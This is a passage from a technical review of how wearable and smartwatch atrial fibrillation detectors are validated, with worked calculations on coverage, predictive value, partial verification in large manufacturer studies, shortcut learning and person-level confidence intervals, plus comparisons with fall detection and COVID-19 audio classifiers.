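RhythmiNet's accuracy, the share of windows it classified correctly, stayed above 0.81 at every level of movement. But a program that always answered "sinus rhythm" might be right about three-quarters of the time, because 18 of the 24 test patients were in the sinus rhythm group. Only six were in the AF group, and the average AUC does not show how much of the decline was in detecting AF. Adding the accelerometer raised this AUC by 4.3%. The accelerometer data could help the network allow for movement, but it could also create a shortcut if patients with AF moved less than the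 others.

### How discarded windows change the result

Coverage is the share of recording time that a system analyses. Many studies calculate sensitivity only for the analysed windows, which can hide most of the missed AF. Suppose a group of people spends 100 hours in AF, and a watch analyses 30 of those hours with a sensitivity of 95%. It detects 28.5 hours of AF. It misclassifies 1.5 hours and gives no answer for the other 70. Its sensitivity over all AF time is therefore

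Se(all) = coverage × Se(analysed) = 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285,

or 28.5%. Coverage here means coverage during AF, which may differ from the overall figure.

By the same calculation, if Bonomi and colleagues' detector had the same 56% coverage during AF as in the rest of the outpatient recordings, it detected about 52% of all AF time, not 93%. Jacobsen and colleagues give enough detail for an exact count. Their simple detector flagged 4,141 of the 5,156 five-minute periods in which the ECG showed AF, or 80%.

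Low coverage matters less for people who are in AF all the time. In the Finnish study, 65 of the 76 AF patients had constant AF, so a single alarm at any hour was enough to identify them. The 30-minute frame could therefore identify 95% of the patients with an hourly sensitivity of only 66%. Someone whose only episode lasts an hour in the afternoon would have roughly an even chance of an alarm. The other 11 patients had AF that came and went. The system detected every episode in nine of them, but one of the 11 had 34 of the group's 47 episodes, so this is weak evidence of how well the system detects short episodes in general.

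Discarding windows also changes the mix of conditions in the test. At the coverage rates that Väliaho and colleagues found, 12 hours of night and 12 hours of day would yield a dataset with 69% of its usable minutes from the night. The mix of people changes too. In Jacobsen and colleagues' study, patients with less than 80% usable time were 74 years old on average, compared with 69 for the rest. Researchers then measure accuracy on a younger and stiller group than the one they recruited. DeepBeat's test in daily life used only windows of excellent quality, so it has a similar limitation.

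A quality filter can discard data because of the disease being studied. Väliaho and colleagues rejected similar shares of data for hand movement, 30.0% in the AF group and 28.9% in the sinus rhythm group. But they rejected 17.5% of the AF group's data for unstable pulse waves, compared with 11.6% in the sinus rhythm group. They suggest that the faster heart rate in AF distorts the waves. Charlton and colleagues show a clean recording that received a low quality score only because the rhythm was irregular. A filter like this lowers coverage during AF, and it can raise the measured specificity by removing premature beats that would have caused false alarms.

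Some systems classify a window and then reject it if the result is uncertain. Sološenko and colleagues tried this with conformal prediction, a method that uses separate data with known labels to decide when a classifier should give no answer. At one setting, it removed 36 to 64% of the interval-based detector's false alarms, but with 12-second disturbances, 26 to 34% of windows had no definite answer. This may be a good trade for a screening device, but only if the people choosing the device know its coverage as well as its specificity.

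### Analysing the pulse only when the wearer is still

Many consumer watches avoid much of the movement problem through activity gating, analysing the pulse only when the accelerometer shows little movement. Jacobsen and colleagues note that the Apple Heart Study took no measurements while participants were physically active. Fitbit's algorithm likewise works during inactivity, and it notifies the wearer only after at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm.

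Gating has an advantage over filters that assess the pulse wave, because it does not directly penalise an irregular rhythm. It also reduces distribution shift, because recordings of resting patients are a better guide to how a watch performs on someone sitting still than on someone running. However, the developer can then claim only that the watch detects AF while the wearer is still. The watch would miss an episode that starts and ends during a long walk, however accurate the classifier is.

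How much AF the watch misses as a result depends on when episodes occur. Merschel and Reinhardt cite several studies in which episodes typically happened at night or in the early morning, so a watch that works mainly during sleep may catch many of them. It would catch fewer in people whose AF comes on with exercise. A long minimum duration increases the number missed, because even an episode during sleep may end before the watch has enough evidence.

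A wrist accelerometer cannot reliably distinguish sleep from lying quietly awake, and the pulse differs between the two. The awake cardioversion patients and sleeping volunteers in the Jawbone study would mostly have been still enough to pass an activity gate, so gating would not have removed the main difference between them.

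## What happens to accuracy outside the clinic

Most of the patients in the previous section were in hospital, even if they could walk around. Few studies have tested the same system on both hospital patients and people in daily life. The best known is *Passive Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Using a Commercially Available Smartwatch*, by Tison, Sanchez and colleagues (2018). Their neural network had an AUC of 0.97 in 51 cardioversion patients, who were lying on their backs or monitored in hospital, and 0.72 in 1,617 people in daily life.

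### One network in two settings

A team from UCSF and the app company Cardiogram used heart rates and step counts from more than 9,500 Apple Watch users, 347 of whom said they had atrial fibrillation. BioPharma Dive reported the sensitivity and specificity in each setting and quoted an accompanying editorial that called the result "humbling".

| | Cardioversion patients | People in daily life |
|---|---|---|
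| People | 51 | 1,617 |
| Reference standard | ECG | Wearer's own report |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity | 98.0% | 67.7% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 67.6% |

Movement probably contributed to the fall in accuracy, but the watch also measured heart rate less often in ordinary use, every few minutes instead of every few seconds as in hospital. Readings that far apart contain very little information about how the interval changes from one beat to the next, which is the main sign of AF in a pulse.

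The task also differed. In hospital, the network had to decide whether a patient was in AF during a particular recording. The comparison between recordings made before and after the shock may have made this easier, for the reasons given in the section on the Jawbone study. In daily life, the network had to decide whether a person had reported persistent AF.

Such reports can be wrong. Someone who had persistent AF last year may have had successful treatment since, and a correct "no AF" would then count as a miss. Suppose the network really had an AUC of 0.97 in daily life, but a fraction m of the people who reported AF were in sinus rhythm. As with DeepBeat's mislabelled windows, comparisons that involve those people would be guesses, so the measured AUC would be

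(1 − m) × 0.97 + m × 0.5.

This equals 0.72 when m is 0.53. Wrong reports could therefore explain the whole fall only if more than half of the people who reported persistent AF were not in AF while they wore the watch. That seems too many, so the network probably did get worse. It is impossible to tell from these data how much of the loss came from movement and how much from the sparser readings.

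Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the chosen threshold, which complicates comparing them. The two daily-life figures are almost equal, which suggests that the team chose a threshold to balance them. A second study shows how much the threshold can matter. *Log-Spectral Matching GAN* (Ding, Lee and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on fingertip recordings from 126 hospital patients in Los Angeles and tested it on wristband recordings from 13 stroke patients in intensive care in San Francisco. The network's sensitivity was only 61%, while its specificity was 99.9%.

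AF made up about 15% of the training windows but 45% of the test windows, so training had biased the network against predicting AF. When the team copied AF windows in the training data until the two classes were about equal, sensitivity rose to 86% and specificity fell slightly, to 98.6%. Copying adds no information about wrist signals, so the imbalance had caused most of the missed AF. With artificial AF signals instead of copies, sensitivity reached 93%. Signal quality also mattered, as the original network did much worse on noisier windows.

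### What an alarm means when AF is rare

Sensitivity and specificity do not tell a wearer how likely an alarm is to be right. For that, Bayes' rule combines them with the prevalence p, the share of people tested who have AF:

P(AF | flagged) = P(flagged | AF) × P(AF) / P(flagged).

The people flagged are a mixture of those with AF, who make up a share Se × p of everyone tested, and those without it, who make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). The positive predictive value is therefore

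PPV = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)].

At a prevalence of 4%, a group of 10,000 people contains 400 with AF and 9,600 without. Tison and colleagues' two sets of figures would give these results:

| | Hospital accuracy | Daily-life accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with AF | 392 | 271 |
| Flagged, without AF | 941 | 3,110 |
| PPV | 29% | 8% |

Even if the network had kept its hospital accuracy, seven in ten alarms would have been false. The loss of accuracy raises that share to more than nine in ten.

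*False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, an analysis of stroke survivors who wore a watch in the Pulsewatch trial, found that false alerts were associated with lower perceived physical well-being and less confidence in managing chronic symptoms.

The same rule applies to windows, where AF is rarer still. If 2% of wearers have AF and they spend a tenth of their time in it, 0.2% of all windows contain AF. The Jawbone study reported a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 99.8%, so the PPV per window would be

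0.999 × 0.002 / (0.999 × 0.002 + 0.002 × 0.998) = 0.50.

Half of the flagged windows would be false alarms, despite an AUC of 0.9999. If a detector misses almost nothing and its false positive rate equals the prevalence, about half of its alarms are wrong. The 2020 follow-up had a sensitivity of 98.5% and a false positive rate of 12% in cardioversion patients. At those rates the PPV would be 1.6%, although most wearers would probably cause fewer false alarms than cardioversion patients.

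### Why watches wait for several positive windows

In the Jawbone example, the odds of AF after one positive window are about 1 to 1. If errors in different windows were independent, each further positive window would multiply the odds by 0.999/0.002, or about 500, so a second positive window would make AF almost certain.

Errors cluster because their causes persist. A loose strap stays loose until the wearer tightens it, and a person with frequent premature beats may have them all day. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 people without AF have false alarms in 1% of their windows, and that the other ten, who have very frequent premature beats, have them in 90%. The average rate is 1.9%. If every window had an independent 1.9% chance of a false alarm, 11 in a row would practically never happen. But for each of the ten people, the chance that 11 given consecutive windows are all false alarms is 0.9¹¹,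 or 31%, so most of them would have such a run within a single night.

Requiring several positive windows removes isolated errors but not persistent ones. This still helps manufacturers a lot, because isolated errors are common. *Using Apple Watch for Arrhythmia Detection* (Apple, 2020) describes the rule for Apple's watch. The watch records a series of beat intervals about every two hours if the wearer is still. If a series is irregular, the watch takes further readings at least 15 minutes apart, and it alerts the wearer if five out of six consecutive readings are irregular within 48 hours. Two regular readings reset the count.

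Fitbit's algorithm uses five-minute windows that start every two and a half minutes. It requires 11 irregular windows in a row, which sets its minimum at 30 minutes, according to *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022). Neighbouring windows share half their signal, so 11 of them contain much less evidence than 11 separate recordings would.

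Apple Watch results show both the benefit and the limit of such rules. In the Apple Heart Study, described below, the PPV was 71% for a single irregular reading and 84% for an alert. If the errors had been independent, an alert based on five irregular readings would have been right nearly every time. Apple's own analysis of some participants suggests why alerts were wrong more often than that. Of 57 people who had an alert while wearing an ECG patch, 45 were in AF, and 11 of the other 12 had a different clinically relevant arrhythmia. These look-alike rhythms can last for hours, so waiting for more readings does not rule them out.

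The rules also make short episodes harder to detect. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, estimate that an unbroken episode would have to last at least 75 minutes to trigger an Apple alert, though repeated shorter episodes might also trigger one if they coincided with the readings. Even a longer episode can be missed if it falls between routine readings.

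### Three studies with a million wearers

Three manufacturers have tested their atrial fibrillation (AF) alerts on very large groups of customers. The Apple Heart Study (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019, *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*) enrolled people who said they did not have AF. Anyone who received an alert could have a video consultation and then get an ECG patch by post, to wear for up to a week. The Fitbit Heart Study had almost the same design, but in the Huawei Heart Study (2019), people who received an alert had a clinical consultation, a resting ECG and a 24-hour ECG.

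| | Apple | Huawei | Fitbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 419,297 | 187,912 | 455,699 |
| Average age | 41 | 35 | 47 (median) |
| People with an alert | 2,161 (0.52%) | about 430 (0.23%) | 4,728 (1.0%) |
| Alerted people with usable follow-up | 450 | 262 | 1,057 |
| AF found at follow-up | 34% | 87% | 32% |
| People with another alert during the ECG | 86 | not applicable | 225 |
| In AF during that alert | 84% | not applicable | 98% |

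In the Apple and Fitbit studies, about a third of the people who had an alert and returned a usable patch had AF while wearing it. They started wearing the patch an average of 13 days after the alert in the Apple study and a median of 19 days after it in the Fitbit study. AF that comes and goes may not return during the week of recording, so a third probably underestimates the share of first alerts that were right.

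The 84% and 98% figures come from alerts that happened while the patch was recording, so they are not affected by a delay between alert and recording. However, everyone in this group had already had one alert, so AF was much more common among them than among ordinary wearers. Lubitz and colleagues warn that the PPV of a first alert in the general population may therefore be lower.

The study had 1,057 people with a usable patch, which showed AF in 340 of them. The watch gave an alert during that week to 230 of those 340 (67.6%) and to 11 of the 717 without AF (1.5%), so by this count 95% of the alerted people had AF. At a prevalence of 2%, the same error rates would lower that share to roughly 47%.

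This is probably too pessimistic. People who have had one alert are more likely to have AF, but they are also more likely to have premature beats or other rhythms that are likely to cause another false alert. The number of alerts in the whole study is better evidence. Only 1.0% of Fitbit wearers had an alert in about four months, so even if every alert was wrong, the false positive rate per person over that time cannot have been much above 1%. For Apple the limit is about 0.5%. Strict rules for alerts kept false alarms rare among ordinary wearers.

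Huawei's 87% is the share of alerted people in whom doctors later confirmed AF, so it is comparable with the 34% and 32%, not with the 84% and 98%. It may be so much higher than the 34% and 32% because doctors confirmed AF in various ways, not only with a patch in one particular week, and because they followed up about 60% of the people with alerts, compared with just over 20% in the other two studies. The people who came for follow-up may also have had more symptoms or more persistent AF than those who did not.

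All three studies lost a large share of their participants. Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) reports that of 2,161 people with an alert, 945 had a first consultation, 658 were sent a patch, and 450 returned one with usable data. In the Fitbit study, the people who had a consultation were slightly younger than those who did not and had slightly fewer heart and circulatory conditions. The two groups may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Some of those who did not have a consultation had gone to their own doctor.

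In the Fitbit study, people wore the device for a median of 23 hours a day, but during the patch week the algorithm could analyse only about eight hours a day, mostly while they slept. Three-quarters of the first alerts in that week came during sleep. Sleeping volunteers like those in the Jawbone study are therefore realistic test subjects for such a device, but this makes the lack of AF during sleep in that study a more serious limitation. Among the Fitbit wearers with AF on the patch, 22% had it only while awake, when the algorithm had little chance of detecting it.

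### The people who never had an ECG

All three studies can estimate how often an alert is right, but none can establish how much AF the watches missed. Calculating sensitivity requires the number of people who had AF but no alert, and those people did not get an ECG. This problem, called partial verification, occurs when whether a person is checked with the reference standard depends on their test result.

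The Fitbit study shows how much uncertainty this leaves. If half of the 4,728 people with an alert had AF (2,364 people), the sensitivity would depend on how common AF was among the 450,971 without one.

| AF among people without an alert | People missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 902 | 72% |
| 1% | 4,510 | 34% |
| 2% | 9,019 | 21% |

The PPV is 50% in every row. A manufacturer could therefore report a high PPV for a watch that missed most AF, and stricter alert rules tend to raise PPV while making a device miss more AF.

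The 67.6% sensitivity in the Fitbit patch week was measured only in people whose watch had already detected an irregular rhythm, so it does not establish how much AF the watch misses in people who have never had an alert. That share may be larger, because the patch wearers' AF episodes were probably longer than average and more likely to occur at rest. On the other hand, the patch report counted any episode of at least 30 seconds, including episodes shorter than the watch was designed to detect, and a longer period of wear would give the watch more chances to detect AF.

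Surveys provide more evidence, though it is weak. MedTech Dive reported that 404 of 929 people who had an Apple alert and completed the final survey said they had a new AF diagnosis. So did 3,070 of 293,015 people without an alert. If all these reports were right, 88% of the people with new diagnoses had not received an alert.

That number is hard to believe. A new diagnosis in 1% of people within a few months is a very high rate for a group with an average age of 41, and if only one person in a hundred misread the question, that would produce about 3,000 mistaken reports. Self-reports were also sometimes wrong in the Fitbit study. All its participants had confirmed at enrolment that they had no AF diagnosis and took no anticoagulants, but doctors excluded 142 of the 1,671 people who came to a consultation because one or the other was untrue. Perez and colleagues stated that they had not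 designed their study to measure sensitivity or specificity, and the survey should not be used to estimate them.

A later study of a newer version of Apple's algorithm avoided partial verification by having participants wear an ECG patch whether or not the watch alerted them. According to a summary posted by Innolitics, 573 people, with and without a history of AF, wore the watch and patch together for up to 13 days. The watch alerted 124 of 140 people with AF (88.6% sensitivity) and gave no alert to 290 of 292 people without AF (99.3% specificity).

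These measurements are better than any the three large studies could provide. But a third of the people analysed had AF, and many of them may have had longer episodes than people whose AF is still undiagnosed. The main analysis also left out 141 of the 573 participants. At a prevalence of 2%, the PPV would be about 73%. However, the specificity estimate is based on only two false alerts, and the uncertainty in specificity alone gives a 95% confidence interval for the PPV of about 42% to 96%.

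Pulsewatch also gave everyone in its watch group an ECG patch for 14 days. Its participants were over 50 and had all had a stroke, so they resemble patients at a high-risk clinic more than the general public. *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* (Wasserlauf, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) compared alerts over six months with the records of implanted heart monitors. An implant can detect episodes the watch missed over a much longer period than a patch can, but everyone in that study had already been diagnosed with AF, and Apple's alerts are meant for people who haven't been.

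As of November 2025, Johnson and colleagues had found no large study that measured sensitivity in its full population. They conclude that people should not use a watch to rule out AF. They also estimate that giving a week-long patch to everyone with an alert would produce 31 million days of ECG worldwide, much of it from young people at low risk of stroke.

### Detecting real falls

Fall detection has a similar problem, except that healthy volunteers serve as the cases rather than as the people without the condition, as they do for AF detectors. Real falls by frail people are rare and hard to record, so developers have often asked healthy volunteers to fall on purpose in a laboratory while wearing an accelerometer.

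*Evaluation of accelerometer-based fall detection algorithms on real-world falls* (Bagalà et al., 2012) tested 13 published algorithms on 29 real falls by patients at high risk of falling. The algorithms had usually shown high sensitivity and specificity on simulated falls. On the real falls, their sensitivity averaged 57% and their specificity 83%. The most sensitive one detected 24 of the 29 falls (83%). During one day of monitoring three of the patients, each algorithm produced between 3 and 85 false alarms.

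A volunteer who drops onto a mat expects the fall and usually lands in one movement. A frail person may grab at furniture or slide down a wall, so the impact is weaker and a threshold set on volunteers' falls misses it. The researchers also had to apply the algorithms to new recordings made with a particular sensor, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. Still, self-report can't explain this result, though it might explain part of Tison and colleagues'.

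Training on real falls helps. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of 143 real falls. Its best method had a sensitivity above 80%, with 0.56 false alarms an hour and an F1 score of 64.6%. These figures imply that slightly more than half of the alarms were correct, and that the test data contained roughly one fall per hour of recording. But someone who wears the device for 16 hours a day and falls once a month would get about 270 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones each month, a PPV of 0.3%.

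### Where accuracy held up

Some AF detectors have kept their accuracy on new groups of people. Moulaeifard and colleagues trained a network on intensive care patients in MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG and tested it, without retraining, on another team's dataset. The AUC for AF was 0.97, compared with 0.96 on the original data, even though the new windows lasted only 10 seconds, a third as long as those used in training, and shorter recordings are usually harder to classify.

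Detection of other rhythms transferred less well. When the network had to distinguish 13 rhythms, its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.83 for normal sinus rhythm and from 0.78 to 0.65 for supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the heart's lower chambers. The team suggest that differences in labelling may explain the fall for sinus rhythm, because their network split it into four types and the new dataset did not.

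Both datasets, however, are clinical fingertip recordings. The result is therefore good evidence that the network did not depend on one hospital's patients or equipment, but not good evidence that it would work on a watch. Moulaeifard and colleagues list the restriction to intensive care and the effects of movement as limitations.

DeepBeat's test in ordinary life comes closer to that situation, and the network found nearly all the AF, but the test used only the cleanest windows. *Wrist-worn device combining PPG and ECG can be reliably used* (Saarinen, Joutsen and colleagues, 2023) tested a different wrist device on 30 Finnish outpatients during 48 hours of normal activity, with a continuous ECG as the reference standard. Sensitivity was 95.6% and specificity 99.2%, as good as many results from patients in hospital beds. All 30 people had been diagnosed with AF, with or without flutter, so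 the detector could not have scored well by distinguishing patients from healthy volunteers. One person with flutter caused 23 of the 55 false alarms, another example of errors clustering.

These figures exclude the five-minute segments that the device could not analyse, which were 46% of all segments and 69% of those between 8 am and 10 pm. The ECG showed about 372 hours of AF in total, and the device correctly flagged 197 hours (2,364 segments), or about 53%.

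## Checks that can be run on data already collected

Recording a new group of people in daily life can take months. A team that already has a hospital cohort and a volunteer cohort can learn a lot without waiting for new data, by regrouping and rescoring its recordings. Most of the checks below require only a record of who supplied each window and what that person was doing at the time.

### Accuracy in each cohort and activity state

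The simplest check is a table with a row for every combination of cohort and activity state. The team counts the people and hours in each row, then calculates sensitivity and specificity separately, with the same threshold throughout. For the test set of the 2018 Jawbone study, the hours are:

| | AF | Sinus rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, awake or sedated | 6 h | 3 h |
| Patients, asleep | none | none |
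| Volunteers, awake | none | none |
| Volunteers, asleep | none | 25 h |

Only three of the eight cells contain data, so the study can measure sensitivity only in patients around the time of cardioversion, and specificity only in those patients and in sleeping volunteers. Only the top row has both rhythms, so no other row can have its own AUC.

The table shows where errors occur but not why. A good result within a row does not rule out shortcuts, because sedation and the order of events still changed along with the rhythm in the top row. If a team divides its data into 20 small groups, one or two may look bad by chance.

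### Predicting the cohort from sinus rhythm

The team can test whether cohort is detectable from the signals by training a second model, with the same design as the AF detector, to classify each window as "patient" or "volunteer". The test must use only windows in sinus rhythm, because all the AF windows come from patients and the model could succeed just by detecting AF. The team must also split the data by person, so that the model can't succeed by recognizing individuals it saw in training (identity confounding).

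An AUC near 0.5 is mildly reassuring, although a larger model or more data might still reveal a difference. An AUC near 1 means that a shortcut exists, but the AF detector may have relied on the rhythm instead.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, ran a similar test on 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. A neural network that used the ECG, age and sex correctly identified the source of 96.9% of recordings. Always guessing the largest source would have been right for 42.4%. The team included every rhythm, so the network could have used differences in how common each disease was. But a network that used only the diagnoses was right for 62.5%, so the ECG, age and sex must have contained many other clues. Some may have been trivial, such as the number of zeros the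 team added to pad shorter recordings.

A successful test does not show which difference the model used. The European project QUMPHY, which also produced the guide by Harris and colleagues, describes this problem in its *Report on validating the uncertainties obtained for existing machine learning* (2026). In one of its attempts to recognise sex from PPG, the researchers could not tell whether the network had detected sex itself, because they had not controlled for age, medication, posture, time of day or whether the recording took place in a laboratory.

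A quick follow-up is to compare the AF detector's output for patients and volunteers in sinus rhythm. If the detector gives patients higher probabilities of AF, it is responding to something other than AF. That could be premature beats or something about the hospital setting, so a cardiologist should review the ECG for the highest-scoring windows.

Neither test is possible with DeepBeat, because its cardioversion group has no windows labelled as sinus rhythm.

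### A baseline without the pulse

A baseline is a simple model that uses only information such as age, movement or time of day. The team trains it on the same people as the AF detector and scores it on the same test set. The imaginary sleep detector in the section on the Jawbone study was such a baseline. Its AUC was 0.946, so an AF detector would have to score well above that on the same test set to provide good evidence that it detected AF.

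Age alone can also be a strong baseline. DeepBeat's cardioversion patients were on average 12 years older than its stress-test group. Suppose ages in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 years, which is an assumed figure. The chance that a random patient is older than a random person from the stress-test group is then

Φ(12 / (12√2)) = 0.76,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is the AUC of a model that uses only age. It is close to the 0.774 that Das and colleagues measured for the retrained DeepBeat network. That network did not have people's ages and could have estimated them only roughly from the pulse wave, so the similarity is no proof that it used age. But it does mean that 0.774 is not an impressive score on such data.

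A stricter test compares a model that uses only the baseline variables with one that also uses the AF detector's output. The difference in AUC measures how much the pulse data adds to the baseline variables.

If a baseline model that uses only background variables, such as age, is poor at telling patients from volunteers, this rules out only those variables as an explanation for the medical AI's accuracy. If the baseline does well, this points to a fault in the data only if the difference it relies on, such as an age gap, is wider in the study than between people with and without the condition in the intended-use population.

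### Matching, and the COVID-19 sound detectors

Matching goes further than a baseline because it removes differences in the chosen variables before the team rescores the classifier. The best worked example comes from attempts to detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found 93 papers that reported evidence that this was possible, 44 of which gave an AUC or F1 score above 0.90.

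The team collected recordings from 67,842 people, who read out a sentence, coughed and exhaled sharply into a phone or computer. All had taken a PCR test, a laboratory test for the virus, and 23,514 were positive. Some participants came from a survey of randomly chosen people and others from the national testing service, where the vast majority had taken a test because they had symptoms.

This recruitment made symptoms a much better guide to infection than they normally are. In the study, 96% of infected people and 27% of uninfected people had symptoms. Coppock and colleagues give 65% and 20% as illustrative figures for the general population. Predicting infection from whether a person had any symptoms would therefore have an AUC of 0.85 in the study but only 0.73 in the general population. The best audio classifier, a neural network that used the spoken sentence, had an AUC of 0.846 when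 the team split the participants at random.

To make the matched test set, the team grouped people who shared a recruitment route, gender and ten-year age band, and who gave the same answers about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptom. From each group, the team randomly chose equal numbers of infected and uninfected people. For example, a group with 40 infected people and six uninfected people would supply six of each.

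| Test set | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 10,177 | 0.846 |
| Regions, ethnicities and first languages held out | 11,121 | 0.800 |
| People who joined later | 30,824 | 0.818 |
| Matched | 1,814 | 0.619 |

The random split had its own training set, but the other three results come from one trained network, so the fall from 0.800 to 0.619 is the fairest measure of the effect of matching. Training on matched data raised the matched score only to 0.635, although that training set was much smaller.

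Even 0.619 may be too high, because matching can remove only recorded differences. People with the same answers may still have had different unreported symptoms or made their recordings in different surroundings. The team looked for such effects and found only inconclusive signs of them.

A matched score also measures something narrower than how well a classifier would work in use. COVID-19 causes coughs, so a classifier that detected them would have some value. To estimate performance in use, Coppock and colleagues assembled a test set with the age, gender and symptom mix of the general population. Under the assumption that 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, the audio classifier had an AUC of 0.733, a model that used a symptom checklist and basic personal details had 0.757, and a model that combined the two had 0.787. Adding audio to the checklist model therefore improved the AUC slightly.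 When the team took into account the benefits and drawbacks of isolating people, neither the checklist model nor the combined model was always better.

For AF, a team could match on age, sex, movement and time of day. It should not match on pulse rate, because AF often raises it and matching would remove part of the disease's real effect. Matching can also leave very little data. In the Jawbone test set, matching on activity state would remove all the volunteers' recordings and leave only the patients' nine hours.

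### Holding out a cohort or hospital

If a team has data from several hospitals, it can hold out each one in turn, as Varoquaux described. A feature that predicts atrial fibrillation in only some hospitals will then lower the score.

Leinonen and colleagues measured how well holding out each data source in turn predicts performance at a new hospital. They set aside one of their five ECG sources, used the other four to estimate the AUC, and compared the estimate with the true result on the fifth. For one network, random splits of the four sources overestimated the AUC by 0.112 on average, while holding out each of the four in turn gave an average error of −0.006. The pattern was similar for the other three models. But the estimates from held-out sources usually varied more, and there were only five sources to test them on.

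Some diagnoses were missing from some sources, so Leinonen and colleagues had to leave them out of the relevant scores. The problem is much worse if all the AF is in one cohort, as in DeepBeat, because holding out that cohort leaves no AF for training. Holding out the volunteers may still be possible if the patients supplied both rhythms, as in the Jawbone study, but the test would then give a specificity for the volunteers and no sensitivity or AUC. A detector that never reported AF would have perfect specificity, so the result means little without a sensitivity measured in other people at the same threshold.

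Testing on held-out groups also fails to reveal any bias that all the groups share. The network in Coppock and colleagues' study kept an AUC of 0.80 on new regions, ethnicities and first languages, and 0.82 on people who joined later, because the link between symptoms and infection was strong in those groups too. A separately collected dataset is a harder test. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* describes earlier experiments in which COVID-19 sound classifiers did markedly worse on a dataset they weren't trained on.

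This kind of test can also identify features that do not transfer. QUMPHY trained networks to detect sleep apnoea from home recordings, then tested them on 30 patients in an Italian stroke unit. Both sets of recordings included periods with and without apnoea. For the better network, adding pulse-wave features to blood oxygen readings raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from 70.6% to 74.3% on the home recordings but lowered it from 69.0% to 67.3% in the stroke unit. The drop is small for a sample of 30 people, but the added features did not improve detection there as they had at home.

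### Reweighting the test set

Importance weighting adjusts a result to a different mix of people or conditions without discarding as much data as matching does. Each window gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_test(x),

where x is a recorded characteristic such as activity state, p_test(x) is how common it is in the test set, and p_target(x) is how common it is in the intended-use population. Windows that are under-represented in the test set therefore count for more.

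Suppose that 80% of the windows without AF in a test set come from sleep, but only a third would in daily life. These figures are invented.

| | Share of test set | Share in daily life | Weight | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | 80% | 33.3% | 0.42 | 99.8% |
| Awake | 20% | 66.7% | 3.33 | 95.0% |

Without weights, the specificity is 0.8 × 99.8% + 0.2 × 95.0% = 98.8%. Weighting lowers it to 96.6%, so the false positive rate nearly triples, from 1.2% to 3.4%.

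Large weights make the result less certain. If the test set had 1,000 windows, its effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², would be about 420. Weighting also assumes that accuracy in each state is the same in the test as in daily life. If the awake people in the test were lying in hospital beds, the 95.0% would be a poor guide to accuracy in people walking to work.

Weighting fails completely if the test set has no data for a condition that occurs in use. If nobody recorded AF during sleep, then p_test(asleep) among AF windows is zero and the weight would require dividing by zero. No choice of weights can produce a sensitivity during sleep. Suppose a third of all AF happens during sleep and the sensitivity while awake is 99.9%. The overall sensitivity could then be anywhere from

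⅔ × 0.999 + ⅓ × 0 = 67%

to

⅔ × 0.999 + ⅓ × 1 = 99.9%.

Software that simply skips the empty group would report 99.9%, the top of that range.

### Count people, not windows

A study's estimates can be very uncertain even with a million windows, because windows from the same person resemble one another. Suppose ten people without AF each supply 1,000 windows. Nine have false positives in 0.1% of their windows, and the tenth, who has frequent premature beats, has them in 10%. The average false positive rate is 1.1%. If all 10,000 windows were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.9% to 1.3%.

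Resampling by person gives a more realistic confidence interval. The team draws a sample of ten people at random, with replacement, from the ten in the study, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the false positive rate using all the windows of each person drawn, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates is the confidence interval. In this example, the person with premature beats is absent from about 35% of the samples and appears three or more times in about 7%. The interval runs from 0.1% to 3.1%, more than seven times as wide as the one that treats windows as independent.

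More windows from the same people add little information. If each person supplies m windows, and the errors in any two of them have correlation ρ, the effective number of windows is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 11 people, 1,000 windows each and a correlation of 0.1, the 11,000 windows are equivalent to about 109 independent ones. Ten times as much data from the same 11 people would raise the effective number only to about 110.

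Published intervals often ignore the fact that many signals can come from the same patient. QUMPHY's best model for estimating breathing rate had an average error of 3.62 breaths a minute on recordings from the stroke unit, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 3.73. The interval came from resampling 1,724 individual signals. But the dataset has only 30 patients and the test set was about a tenth of it, so the signals probably came from a few people. The interval is therefore almost certainly too narrow for predicting the error in new patients.

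Resampling is no use when a classifier makes no mistakes, because every resample then has no mistakes either. In that case there is an exact bound. If the classifier gets a share q of all people wrong, the chance that it gets all n people in a test right is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The Jawbone test set had 11 people, so even if the network had given the right overall result for every one of them, the true error rate could be as high as 24% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

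| People tested, none misclassified | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Sensitivity depends only on people with AF. The limit is 35% for the seven Jawbone patients and 53% for the four people with AF in DeepBeat's test in daily life. These limits also assume that the people tested are a random sample of those who will use the device. If they are all cardioversion patients, the error rate among other people with AF could be higher than these limits.

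### Adapting the signal to the classifier

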